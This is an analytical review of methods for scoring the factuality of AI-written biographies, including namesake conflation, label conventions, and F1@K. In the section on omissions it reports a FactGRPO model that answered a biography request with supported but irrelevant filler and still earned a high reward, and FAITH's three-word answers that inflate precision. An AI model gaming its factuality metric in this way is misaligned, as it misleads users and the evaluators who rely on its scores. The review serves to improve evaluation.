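Chiang and Lee randomly selected 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list articles about people or things with the same name. Each name belonged to 4.6 entries on average. For each name, a search program retrieved five 100-word passages from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and a model had to write a short biography using only those passages. The passages kept their article titles, such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", which often gave a clear hint about which person a passage described.

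Three freelancers with fact-checking experience labelled 100 biographies from each of three models. The table shows their results as percentages and the gap in percentage points. The last column gives the same gap as measured by the automatic version.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Gap | People a reader would see | People actually described | Automatic gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 6.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
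| Llama 2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 16.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 8.9 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 7.3 |

Llama's biographies each contained facts about 1.7 people on average but read as if they were about one. Llama scored higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee explain that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which leads to a high FActScore, while Tulu copied less but was better at keeping facts about different people separate. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate short biography for each person it found.

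The gap probably overstates conflation somewhat. For FActScore, annotators could use any Wikipedia article they were shown or could find, but for D-FActScore they could use only the linked person's article. A true claim supported only by an article about, say, the subject's employer would therefore widen the gap even if no namesake was involved. This may explain why ChatGPT had a gap of six points even though it rarely merged people.

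When two annotators labelled the same biography, they agreed on how many people it described 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. They agreed less often on whether a claim was supported, 74% of the time for Llama and about 85% for the other two models. Only ten biographies per model had two annotators, so these percentages are rough.

The automatic version ranked the three models in the same order as the annotators did, but its D-FActScores were higher and its gap for Llama was only about half as large. Its scores for individual biographies correlated at 0.75 with the annotators' scores. The automatic version is good enough to show that a model has a problem with namesakes, but not to measure the problem precisely.

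Chiang and Lee then ran it on all 500 names and added two models, Llama 2 70B and Vicuna 7B. The gaps were 8.6 points for the smaller Llama, 8.4 for the larger one, 5.7 for Tulu, 2.3 for Vicuna and 1.5 for ChatGPT. These are smaller than the "over 10%" that the paper's abstract gives for open models. The larger Llama described more people per text but was hardly better at separating them. Replacing the prompt examples with ones about ambiguous names did not consistently help either.

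All five models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures provide little evidence of how often current models merge different people into one biography. The reason for using D-FActScore still holds, because it corrects a fault in the scoring rule.

### When the best match is the wrong person

If a biography appears to describe one person, D-FActScore compares it with each candidate and keeps the highest score. This is reasonable when the prompt contains only a name, since any person with that name is a fair answer, but it is too generous when the user meant a particular person. If the prompt asks for Edda Vornholt the chess player and the model writes an entirely accurate biography of Edda Vornholt the botanist, D-FActScore matches it to the botanist and gives it 100%.

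When a prompt names a profession, the evaluator should therefore check the answer against evidence about the person the prompt describes, even if the answer fits someone else well. For example, a web search would probably confirm the claims about William Estes in the answer about John Estes, but those claims don't help someone who asked about John.

The evaluator also can't assume that the subject is the most famous person with the name. Chiang and Lee looked at cases where the models were given passages about several people with the same name but wrote about just one. The models chose the person with the most-viewed Wikipedia article only 45% to 55% of the time.

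A profession does not always identify a person. *DnDScore* (2024) discusses a true claim about the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera. When a model rewrote the claim to stand on its own and make clear who was meant, it gave him the name Conrado Aguilar Jáuregui, which belongs to a different Mexican wrestler. DnDScore judges the original and rewritten claims together, which avoids rejecting the original.

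People without a Wikipedia article are harder to match. If the subject has no article but a namesake does, a program that always picks the best match will pick the namesake, so it must be able to return "none of these". *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) describes a system with this option. The system gives a model the new name, the fact it appeared in, and short descriptions of the candidates. If none fits, the model writes a description of the new person and searches again with it before creating a new entry.

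Chiang and Lee acknowledge that they tested only people in Wikipedia, where each person has a separate article. On the open web, an evaluator must first work out which pages are about the same person. Their example is a doctoral student in computer science whose name appears on a LinkedIn profile and several pages of Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers. The evaluator could check whether the profile links to one of those pages, or whether both connect to the student's homepage. This works only for people who maintain such links, so it would not help identify the subject of a 1950s newspaper report.

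They also point out that true claims can combine into a false text even when no two people share a name. "Because Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan, the population of Tokyo is about 14 million" contains two true facts and an absurd connection between them, which D-FActScore would not detect.

### Different spellings and shared surnames

One person may also appear under several names. If the botanical society's obituary calls her "Edda Fornholt", an evaluator that requires an exact match will miss it and mark a true claim unsupported. If it accepts every similar name, it will use more evidence about other people.

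A small difference between two names may or may not mean that they belong to different people. Min and colleagues attribute 5% of the disagreements between their annotators to cases involving two different people, such as Carlos J. Alfonso and Carlos Alfonso. Presumably each annotator had read about a different man. With many other names, a middle initial that appears in only one source would not indicate a different person.

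It helps to let the evaluator mark a match as ambiguous. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) includes this option in a test on historical names from the Mongol world, which appear in several scripts and spellings. A model receives two names with some evidence and divides its confidence among three answers: same person, different people, or ambiguous. A biography evaluator could use the same three answers for each search result.

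Extra context reduces the confusion caused by shared names but does not remove it. *"PRISM" Is Not All You Need* (2026) measures this for the names of methods in scientific papers, which researchers often reuse. Each query included the method's name and a clue about the research. A standard word-matching search put the right paper first in 85.1% of cases when the method's name was unique, but in only 59.4% when other papers used the same name. The size of the drop may differ for people, but adding "botanist" to a query may still not be enough to find the right person.

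### The case of Ashley MacIsaac

In December 2025, a First Nation north of Halifax, Nova Scotia, cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after reading an AI-generated Google summary about him. According to The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025), the summary falsely stated that he had been convicted of offences including sexual assault and internet luring and was on the national sex offender registry. MacIsaac said he later learned that the content came from online articles about a man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name.

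He also said that Google had apologised. The Sipekne'katik First Nation apologised publicly for acting on incorrect information that had harmed his reputation and livelihood. CKOM reported that he had feared for his safety on stage. Google Canada said at the time that it often changes its summaries and uses cases of misinterpreted web content to improve them.

MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario for $1.5 million in February 2026, arguing that the summary feature was defectively designed. Ridder (2026) reports in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* that a notice filed on 29 July ended the case without giving reasons. No court had tested the claims.

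If MacIsaac's account of the source is right, the evidence in his case existed but concerned another man, whereas nobody could have found a crime matching the story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen. A verifier that reads only search snippets could easily repeat the mistake, because news articles tend to give a full name once and use the surname afterwards. A snippet from the middle of such an article might mention the conviction of "MacIsaac" without a first name.

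D-FActScore would count the accusations as unsupported, though with no more weight than a wrong date of birth.

### A procedure for checking identity

The safest approach is to settle who the subject is before looking for evidence:

1. **Fix an identifier.** Record the person's Wikidata entry, the exact title of their Wikipedia article or, for a researcher, a profile page. Add a few distinguishing details, such as dates, profession, places and known spellings of the name. These should come from a source other than the biography under test, which may already have merged two people.
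2. **Check for namesakes.** *mimeo* (2026) describes a program that collects public material by experts. It first runs one web search and asks a model whether the name is ambiguous. If so, the user chooses the right person, or the program stops and asks for a distinguishing detail. An evaluator should stop in the same way, because guessing would affect every claim that follows.
3. **Keep the identity separate from the claim.** *DeepRefine* (2026) gives an example in which a program replaces "Ray Taylor" in a database with "Ray Taylor (1888-12-01 to 1952-02-15)". Such a label is useful for telling people apart but, like Ann Jansson's date of birth, should stay out of the claim itself.
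4. **Judge each search result twice.** The verifier first decides whether the page concerns the subject, somebody else or an uncertain person. It considers the claim only if the page concerns the subject.
5. **Treat evidence about a namesake as no evidence.** It can neither support a claim nor contradict it. The chess player's death in 2003 does not refute the claim that the botanist died in 1987.

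The details used in step 4 must not include the claim being tested. Suppose the claim is that Vornholt received her doctorate in 1929, and a page mentions an E. Vornholt who received one that year. If the evaluator uses the year to identify her and then uses the page to confirm the year, it has assumed what it was supposed to check. The page needs to match on another detail, such as her work on mosses.

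Checking the same claim with and without the identifying details can help find the mistakes that remain. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes a test of this kind for claims that have lost their context. If adding the context changes the verdict, the claim may have been missing something important. For a biography, a changed verdict is a good reason to look for a namesake among the search results.

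A human check of the evaluator should cover its evidence as well as its verdicts. Otherwise, the evaluator can get credit for accepting a true claim about a botanist based on a page about a chess player with the same name. In a test with several documents about people who shared a name, Gunjal and Durrett counted a verdict as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on the right person's document.

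These rules will lower some scores, especially for obscure people, because many short pages give too little detail to show which person they are about. Reporting how many claims lost their only support at this stage helps readers see whether a low score reflects the biography or the difficulty of identifying its subject.

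## Telling unsupported claims from false ones

Evidence about the right person may neither confirm nor contradict a claim. FActScore labels such a claim Not-supported, the same label it gives to contradicted claims. To see how many claims with this label might be true, Min and colleagues took 30 of them from ChatGPT's biographies of people in the two rarest bands, searched the whole web, and found supporting evidence for three. One was that Hibo Wardere had published a memoir about her fight against female genital mutilation in Britain. Google Books lists the book, but Wikipedia did not mention it.

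That true claim lowered ChatGPT's score by as much as an invented conviction would have. The difference matters a great deal to the person described. It also matters to an editor, who can usually use the source to correct a claim it contradicts, but has to look further or delete the claim if the source doesn't cover it.

### A third label

The usual remedy is a separate label for claims that the evidence does not settle. This label goes back to *FEVER* (2018), a dataset for building and testing programs that check claims against Wikipedia. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), which describes a competition based on the dataset, reports that people wrote 185,445 claims and annotators compared them with the introductions of Wikipedia articles, labeling each claim Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo.

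*A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) explains that programs in the competition had to return the sentences that supported or refuted a claim, but a NotEnoughInfo verdict came without evidence. Such a verdict means only that a search failed, possibly because the search was poor. To check for missed evidence, expert annotators with no time limit searched all of Wikipedia for evidence on 1% of the data. The ordinary annotators had found only 72% of the experts' evidence, although 95% of what they chose was sound.

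One good sentence is often enough to label a claim correctly, so this does not mean that 28% of the labels were wrong. In an internal check of 227 examples, 91.2% were judged correct. But about 17% of claims needed more than one sentence, and missing one could result in a supported claim being labelled NotEnoughInfo.

Five annotators labelled each of 7,506 claims, with a Fleiss kappa of 0.68. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Correcting the FActScore study's agreement rates in a similar way gives roughly 0.93 for InstructGPT, 0.82 for ChatGPT and 0.73 for PerplexityAI. FActScore's annotators never had to decide whether a source contradicted a claim or did not mention it, which probably made it easier to agree.

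Later evaluators kept the three categories but changed their names. *FactBench* (2024), which tests models on requests from real users, calls unsettled claims "undecidable" and contradicted ones "unsupported". *LLMpedia* (2026), a project in which language models write an encyclopedia from what they learned in training, calls contradicted claims "refuted" and unsettled ones "insufficient". Song and colleagues, in their cross-lingual biography study, use "unsupported" for unsettled claims.

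| Evaluator | Evidence confirms the claim | Evidence contradicts it | Evidence does not settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Supported | Not-supported | Not-supported |
| FEVER | Supported | Refuted | NotEnoughInfo |
| VeriScore, automatic version | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| FactBench | Supported | Unsupported | Undecidable |
| Cross-lingual biography study | Valid | Contradicted | Unsupported |
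| LLMpedia | Supported | Refuted | Insufficient |

"Unsupported" therefore has three meanings in the table. A report that 10% of a model's claims were unsupported could mean that those claims were wrong or that nobody found any information about them.

### What counts as a contradiction

The verification prompt in *LLMpedia* has a rule that missing evidence never refutes a claim. A claim is refuted only if the evidence contains a statement that cannot be true at the same time, for example that an organisation was founded in 1920 when the claim gives 1850. The paper explains that without this rule a model tends to treat "the evidence does not mention X" as "the evidence refutes X", which inflates the number of claims counted as false.

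Two errors that Song and colleagues found show how the rule works in a biography. One text gave the singer Juliette Gréco's date of birth as 6 February 1927 instead of 7 February. That is a contradiction, because a person has only one date of birth. Another text placed the composer Franghiz Ali-Zadeh at the Moscow Conservatory, but according to the source she studied piano at the Azerbaijan State Conservatory. This was probably a mistake too, but people can study at two conservatories, so the source alone does not refute it. Degrees, jobs, awards and marriages raise the same difficulty.

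A claim with several parts needs a further rule. In the prompt from *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), one contradicted part is enough to refute the whole claim, even if the evidence supports the rest. *DeepFact* (2026), which checks long research reports, similarly labels a whole sentence inconclusive or contradicted if one part of it is. The last sentence about Edda Vornholt would therefore count as contradicted because of her year of death, although her work on mosses is well documented. The share of text counted as contradicted thus depends on the size of the units being labeled as well as the number of mistakes.

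### How often each label occurs

Outright contradictions are rare in most of the published counts.

| Material | Supported | Contradicted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 claims of eight kinds, labelled by VeriScore's annotators | 55% | 2.8% | 42.2% |
| English biographies extended from articles in other languages, range over 27 set-ups | 66–84% | 0.3–2.1% | 16–33% |

The second row comes from Song and colleagues, who gave three models English Wikipedia biographies of women, each with material from a French, Chinese or Azerbaijani article about the same woman. They extracted the claims from each text the models wrote and compared them with the claims in both articles. A claim was contradicted if it conflicted with any claim retrieved for comparison. If none conflicted, the claim was valid when one of them fully covered it and unsupported otherwise.

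They then added contradicted and unsupported claims together and called the total "hallucination". It ranged from 16% to 34% of claims, but contradictions made up only 1% to 7% of that total. The name is defensible for this task because the models were supposed to add only what the articles contained. But the total doesn't measure how many claims were false, since some unsupported claims may have been true details from the models' training, and others may have been only slightly more specific than the source.

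### Degrees of belief

Some evaluators use a graded scale of verdicts. *PolitNuggets* (Zhu, 2026) tests AI agents that search the web and compile the careers of 400 politicians. A judge model compares each fact with saved web passages and labels it "true", "likely true", "uncertain" or "false". In the prompt, Zhu tells the judge to be "progressive" and choose "likely true" if the evidence is thin or ambiguous.

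This leniency is meant to let the benchmark credit obscure facts missing from its reference list. It does little harm when the fact is a term as deputy minister. If the fact is a conviction, an ambiguous passage is a reason for caution, but under the same instruction a vague hint would be enough to rate the crime as probable.

Zhu reports two checks of the judge. Human scores for 40 officials correlated with the judge's at 0.87, and an independent search found 82 errors among 2,243 accepted facts, or 3.7%. Neither check shows how reliable a "likely true" verdict is, because Zhu does not report how often the judge gave each verdict. The error rate also covers only accepted facts, so it does not show how many correct facts the judge rejected.

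The same study uses a second prompt to rate each entry from 1 to 5 against the reference list. The lowest rating means that an entry has no basis in the list. The prompt labels such an entry a hallucination, although the list may be incomplete. An entry can also get the top rating without containing any information. In the published example, about the Norwegian politician Erik Solheim, "sibling NA" counts as fully supported.

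### When silence is evidence

A strict rule against inferring anything from what a source leaves out is safe, but people reasonably break it, as Min and colleagues did when they reviewed 30 of PerplexityAI's Not-supported claims. The table gives the full breakdown.

| Problem | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence in Wikipedia contradicts a word, number or name | 10 | The baseball player Eric Hacker was named Pitcher of the Year (he was Pitcher of the Week) |
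| A sentence contradicts the claim in some other way | 3 | *Zero* (2018) was a successful film (it was a commercial failure) |
| The page lacks something it should mention if the claim were true | 7 | Julia Faye appeared in *Cleopatra* (1934) |
| The claim is an opinion | 5 | A journalist's praise of Chadwick Boseman, copied as fact |
| The claim is irrelevant | 1 | Little information is available about Zamfir Arbore |
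| Wikipedia is inconsistent and partly wrong | 1 | *Kick* brought Sajid Nadiadwala several awards for a first-time director (he won one) |
| The annotator made a mistake | 3 | Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul* |

Individual Wikipedia sentences contradicted 13 of the 30 claims, or 43%. Min and colleagues call the seven claims that Wikipedia didn't address "page-level contradictions", and including them raises the share to 67%. Under *LLMpedia*'s rule, all seven would be "insufficient". With only 30 claims, either percentage could easily be off by about 17 points. PerplexityAI worked from search results, so many of its errors were garbled versions of documented facts. A model writing about obscure people from memory would probably make more claims that Wikipedia doesn't address.

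The seven cases are not equally convincing. A reader would expect Faye's page or the film's to mention her part, but an article about an actor like Kang Ji-hwan could easily leave out his gifts to charity.

The difference depends on how likely the source would be to mention the fact if it were true. Let *c* be that probability, and let *p* be the probability that the claim is true before anyone looks. If the source never mentions false claims of this kind, then after a search that finds nothing

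probability that the claim is true = *p*(1 − *c*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)].

The table starts from *p* = 50% and uses invented values of *c*.

| Claim | Source that does not mention it | *c* | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| An actress appeared in a film | A complete filmography | 95% | 5% |
| An actor gave money to charity | An ordinary encyclopedia article | 20% | 44% |
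| A private man has three sons | National newspapers | 1% | 50% |
| The same man is in prison for murdering two of them | National newspapers | 99% | 1% |

The last two rows resemble the case of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. If newspapers mentioned neither his family nor a double murder, that would be a strong reason to doubt the murder conviction, even though he is not a public figure, but no reason to doubt that he has three sons. FActScore would give both claims the same label.

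*c* can also be low for accusations of misconduct, because a university may deal privately with a botanist who falsified specimens, and newspapers sometimes withhold a convicted person's name. It may also be small when the search gives a verifier only five passages from a long article, even if the article contains a complete filmography. An evaluator could therefore keep the label "unresolved" but mark the claims that a source of this kind would normally mention, as long as someone has checked that the relevant page or list is complete.

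### How much could be true

Suppose a verifier checks 100 claims and finds 60 supported, 10 contradicted and 30 unresolved. If the 70 settled verdicts are right, between 60% and 90% of the claims are true, depending on how many of the unresolved ones are true. The width of this range always equals the unresolved share, so only more evidence can narrow it.

Most published scores turn this range into one number, and the result depends on the convention.

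| Treatment of the 30 unresolved claims | Result |
|---|---|
| Count them as errors, as FActScore does | 60% |
| Leave them out | 60 of 70, or 86% |
| Count only contradicted claims as errors | 90% |

The convention can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second model has 70 supported, 20 contradicted and 10 unresolved claims. It scores higher than the first model if unresolved claims count as errors (70% against 60%), but lower if only contradicted claims do (80% against 90%). The share of its claims that are true is between 70% and 80%, while the first model's is between 60% and 90%, so we can't tell from these counts which model is more truthful.

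The same calculation casts doubt on the conclusion in *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a later paper from the encyclopedia project, that the model does not make more false claims about remote subjects. The project works outwards from its starting point to increasingly remote subjects, and the paper covers 20,092 claims about 2,010 of them. The share of claims found true fell from 94% for the nearest subjects to 56% for the most remote, while the share found false stayed below 2%. *LLMPEDIA* attributes the fall to evidence that does not cover all of the model's knowledge.

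That may be right, but the figures don't show it. For the most remote subjects, more than 40% of the claims were unresolved, so the false share could be anywhere from almost nothing to 44%. We should also expect few refuted claims where there is little evidence, because refuting a claim takes evidence. If exactly 2% of claims had been false for both the least and the most remote subjects, refuted claims would have risen from 2.1% to 3.4% of the claims that could be settled.

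Wrong verdicts shift the range. In the first example, if 3 of the 60 claims judged supported are false and 1 of the 10 judged contradicted is true, the share of true claims is between 58% and 88%. Measuring how often verifiers make such mistakes requires testing the evaluator.

When two verifiers disagree and neither is clearly better, researchers can report both results. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) did this for 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, a service that generates answers from Reddit comments. MiniCheck, a model built for fact-checking, classified 28.8% of the claims as unsupported, and a general language model classified 11.0% that way. Both rejected 8.7% of the claims, and at least one rejected 31.1%. The paper treats the 8.7% as a conservative signal and acknowledges that the true rate is unknown. Unlike the range from 60% to 90%, 8.7% and 31.1% are not strict limits on the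 true rate of unsupported claims, because both verifiers can make the same mistake. Even the true rate would not be the share of false claims, because a claim can lack support and still be true.

### Serious and trivial errors

Separating contradicted from unresolved claims still gives the wrong baseball award the same weight as a false report of a conviction. There appears to be no established scale of severity for errors in biographies. Evaluators who give unequal marks tend to base them on the strength of the evidence. *Trust Before Fusion* (Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov, 2026) gives an answer 1 point if it is supported, 0.5 if partially supported, 0.25 if uncertain and 0 if unsupported. In a separate check of individual claims, it gives uncertain ones 0. Applied to the example with 60 supported and 30 unresolved claims, the two rules would give 67.5% and 60%, whatever the uncertain claims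 are about.

A severity-weighted precision would divide the total weight of the supported claims by the total weight of all claims. In the biography of Edda Vornholt, eight of ten claims are supported and one of the other two accuses her of fraud. If every other claim has a weight of 1, the score depends on the weight of the accusation:

| Weight of the fraud accusation | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
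| 5 | 57% |
| 20 | 28% |

Neither the biography nor the encyclopedia shows which weight is right. Weighting can also inflate the score of a biography with many unsupported claims. For example, a biography of a real murderer might contain a well-documented conviction and ten ordinary claims, five of them unsupported. Its unweighted precision is 6 out of 11, or 55%. If the conviction has a weight of 10, the score rises to 75%, because one serious claim that is easy to get right outweighs the five unsupported ones. Subtracting points only for errors would avoid this, but the penalty would still depend on how the text is split into claims. The story about Holmen could yield one accusation or five, depending on whether the victims, the sentence and the attempted murder are counted separately.

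It is also unclear how to score an unresolved accusation. A measure of truthfulness should penalize it less than a contradicted one, since it may be true. But if the accusation is false, it harms the person accused just as much whether or not a source refutes it.

A simpler solution is to leave precision unweighted and separately count the biographies that contain an unsupported accusation of a crime or other serious misconduct. The evaluator needs a fixed list of the kinds of accusations that count, and a person should read every case. The sample also has to be large. If one biography in 500 contained a false accusation, a study of 183 people would have a 69% chance of finding none.

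## Measuring what a biography leaves out

Precision depends only on the claims a model makes, so the easiest way to raise it is to make fewer of them. A biography that stops after "Edda Vornholt was a botanist" is unlikely to be wrong. Models also tend to put their most reliable claims first, so cutting a text short usually removes the claims most likely to be wrong.

Amatya and colleagues found an extreme case in FAITH, which had the highest biography precision of the training methods they compared (37%) but only 0.4 supported claims per biography. Its biographies averaged three words, compared with 274 for the untrained model, a difference that precision does not show. FAITH's developers present it as a general way to make models more factual, but its training examples are questions with short answers, and the trained model kept answering in that style when asked for a biography.

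Models that do write biographies can also have similar precision but differ widely in how many supported claims they make. In the automatic test by Min and colleagues, the open models Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B both had a precision of about 40%. But Alpaca made 17 claims per biography and Vicuna 46, so a reader would get about 7 supported claims from Alpaca and 18 from Vicuna.

### F1@K

The usual remedy is F1@K, which *FactCorrector* credits to Wei and colleagues, the developers of SAFE. Let *S* be the number of supported claims in a biography, *T* the number of all its claims, and *K* the number of supported claims that the evaluator considers enough. Then

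*P* = *S* ÷ *T*

*R* = *S* ÷ *K*, or 1 if *S* is larger than *K*

F1@K = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

and the score is 0 if the biography has no supported claims. *P* is precision and *R* stands in for recall. F1@K is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two, so high precision cannot make up for a very short text. With *K* set to 20, FAITH's average F1@K was 0.04, compared with 0.37 for the untrained model.

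The result depends on *K*. Suppose that one biography has 9 supported claims out of 10 and another has 24 out of 40.

| *K* | 9 of 10 supported | 24 of 40 supported |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 14 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The short biography is better if a reader needs only five supported claims and worse if a reader needs twenty. The two biographies score the same at *K* = 14. The ranking depends on *K*, which only expresses how much detail the evaluator wants.

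When a biography has fewer than *K* supported claims, the formula simplifies to 2*S* ÷ (*T* + *K*). With *K* = 20, the short biography scores 0.60. An eleventh claim would raise the score to 0.65 if supported and lower it to 0.58 if not, so adding it raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is above 30%. In general, the threshold is half the current score. Training a model to maximise F1@K would therefore reward some claims that are more likely to be unsupported than supported, until the biography had *K* supported claims. After that, a new claim raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be supported than the average claim already in the text.

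A fixed *K* also unfairly penalizes biographies of people with few documented facts. If a source contains only six facts about someone, a biography that states all six and nothing else has an F1@20 of 0.46. Any further claim would lower the score, because the source could not support it.

### Where K comes from

Evaluators often set *K* to the median number of claims in the answers they are comparing, so *K* depends on which models they include. Amatya and colleagues calculated F1@K for the same biographies using medians from five groups of models. One group included five versions of FAITH, whose very short answers lowered the median to 5. A single model scored alone gave a median of 29. The table shows three of the five values.

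| Model | *K* = 5 | *K* = 20 | *K* = 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactGRPO | 0.464 | 0.399 | 0.347 |
| Untrained | 0.442 | 0.371 | 0.331 |
| FLAME | 0.435 | 0.367 | 0.326 |
| FactAlign | 0.427 | 0.357 | 0.315 |
| KnowRL | 0.421 | 0.350 | 0.311 |
| FAITH | 0.164 | 0.049 | 0.034 |

The untrained model's score falls by 0.11 between the first column and the last, although its biographies are the same. This drop is four to seven times FactGRPO's lead over the untrained model. F1@K scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers used the same *K*.

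The ranking, however, is the same at all five values of *K*, probably because every method except FAITH produced biographies of similar length, averaging 23 to 30 claims. The ranking is more likely to change when one model writes ten claims and another forty, as in the invented example.

The choice of *K* can also affect whether an improvement is statistically significant. With *K* fixed at 20 and irrelevant claims removed, FactGRPO scored 0.342 and the untrained model 0.325, the only significant F1@K improvement on biographies. Adding one more FactGRPO run to the group would have moved the median to 23, and at that value the improvement was no longer significant. Amatya and colleagues kept *K* at 20 so that one run could not change all the other results. Choosing *K* before seeing any answers and publishing the scores for several values is safer still.

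*K* also has to suit the way the evaluator splits text. Wanner and colleagues got 20 claims per biography with one splitting method and 42 with another, so a *K* of 20 could be hard to reach with the first and trivial with the second. Human-written biographies are a more stable standard than a group of models. The ones Min and colleagues scored for comparison averaged 29 claims under their splitting method.

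### A count ignores importance

F1@K rewards a biography for containing enough supported claims, whatever they are about. The short biography of Mary I that Min and colleagues use as an example leaves out how she became queen after losing her place in the succession. Adding that explanation would add one or two supported claims to *S*, but so would adding the names of two of her stepmothers.

A claim can be supported without being about the subject. Amatya and colleagues describe a FactGRPO model that was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. It replied that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil, and named some well-known designers. The answer's training reward for factual accuracy was 0.93 out of 1, which implies at least 13 supported claims. An evaluator that did not check relevance would give it an F1@20 of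 about 0.8, roughly twice the average of the best model in the table.

A relevance check would reduce the score to zero, but it only tests whether a claim is about the person. A claim naming Vornholt's primary school would pass, as would one describing her main scientific work.

*FactCorrector* reports comprehensiveness, a measure of coverage from Dejl and colleagues (2025), alongside the count. Comprehensiveness is the number of facts an answer covers divided by the number it covers plus the number it misses. The tests ran *FactCorrector*'s correction method and several others on ChatGPT's 183 biographies from the FActScore study. The changes below are for *FactCorrector*'s method and are approximate, because the paper gives relative gains on a different scale.

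| Model used for correcting and scoring | Change in *R* | Change in comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | +40% | +12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +25% | +19% |
| Granite 4.0 Small | +11% | +3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | +34% | +27% |

Both measures improved with every model, but the count improved more. A likely reason is that correcting a wrong date adds a supported claim without covering a new subject. The measures can also move in opposite directions. When gpt-oss-120b rewrote the biographies from memory, *R* fell by about 10% while comprehensiveness rose by about 6%. The same model did the scoring, so small changes like these deserve some caution, but they suggest that *R* is a poor substitute for a measure of what is missing.

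### Recall against a list of facts

Measuring true recall requires a list of facts that the biography should contain, and making that list is the hard part. The evaluator then looks for each listed fact in the biography, which is the reverse of a precision check. Recall is the share of listed facts found.

One approach is to collect facts from good answers. FactRBench, a benchmark released in 2025 with the evaluator VeriFact, builds its reference lists from answers written by strong models and by people. Its developers found that high precision did not always come with high recall.

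Zhu built the reference lists for PolitNuggets from the research of the AI agents under test. The benchmark covers 200 American legislators and 200 cabinet politicians from other countries. An agent's fact went on the list if the judge model found support for it in the web passages the agent had saved. The lists contain more than 10,000 facts, or roughly 25 per person. Zhu's main scores leave out facts that were already in the person's Wikipedia article, because the benchmark is meant to test whether agents can find what Wikipedia lacks.

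To match a career entry on the list, an agent had to give the right role, organisation and years. The table shows the results, in per cent, for agents that started with the Wikipedia article.

| System | Precision, US | Recall, US | Precision, other countries | Recall, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 91.2 | 67.8 | 89.2 | 57.7 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 89.0 | 70.3 | 87.2 | 62.0 |
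| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.6 | 52.9 | 86.7 | 57.9 |
| Qwen-3 225B | 81.6 | 38.3 | 76.0 | 31.0 |
| Qwen-3 80B | 81.1 | 38.9 | 74.8 | 27.6 |

Zhu ran most of these tests in late 2025, and newer agents may well find more facts, so the pattern in the results matters more than the exact percentages. On American politicians, Grok-4-Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost the same precision, but Grok found 70% of the listed facts and Gemini 53%. A reader who compared only their precision would miss nearly all of the difference between them. Zhu concludes that the agents mostly failed by overlooking facts, particularly isolated ones, and only occasionally by making things up.

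A stricter version of the test also required the exact official title and dates correct to within one month. Grok's recall on American politicians then fell from 70% to 45%. Many of the additional facts counted as missing were in the biography but had a wrong or incomplete detail, so the lower figure mixes errors with omissions.

### What a pooled list can miss

A list made from the agents' own findings omits any fact that every agent missed. Suppose there are 40 facts about a politician, the agents together find 30, and one of them finds 21. Its measured recall is 70% (21 of 30), but its true recall is 53% (21 of 40). The scores in the table are therefore probably too high. The problem may be worse for politicians outside the United States, since evidence about them is often in languages the agents read less well. If so, the real gap between the two groups is larger than the table suggests.

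Zhu inspected some career timelines by hand to check the lists' coverage. Before calculating an agent's score, Zhu also adds the agent's supported new discoveries to the list, so that the agent doesn't lose precision for finding something new. The list still lacks any facts that nobody found.

The published list for the Norwegian politician Erik Solheim has 36 entries. By Zhu's labels, Grok-4-Fast fully matched 23 of them, partially matched 5 and missed 8. Its biography mentions his parents, both marriages, all four children and his time as a minister. It leaves out his year as an air force conscript, a spell on his party's central executive committee, a second period as a special adviser at the foreign ministry, and five roles after 2018, mostly on the boards or advisory bodies of environmental organisations. The biography also mentions his presidency of the Europe-Asia Center, which the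 judge accepted as supported but the list omits.

An unweighted recall of 23 out of 36, or 64%, makes this biography look worse than it is, because it gives a seat on a hydropower association's board the same weight as more than four years as environment minister. If Grok had found the eight missing entries but left out all of Solheim's ministerial and parliamentary posts, its recall would have been higher, but the biography would have been far less useful.

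### The computer scientists

Du and colleagues took a different approach, listing facts about 524 computer scientists before any model wrote their biographies. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* used these lists to score Gemini 2.5 Pro's biographies. It pooled the facts about everyone, so a scientist with twelve listed facts influences the score four times as much as one with three.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also judges whether a biography is consistent with a fact, by majority vote over five separate judgements. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* cites Du and colleagues' finding that this method has over 95% agreement with human annotators. That check must have used an older model, since Gemini 2.5 Pro did not exist in 2023. The later study was designed to estimate the score cheaply from a small number of reliable verdicts, not to rank models by how complete their biographies are.

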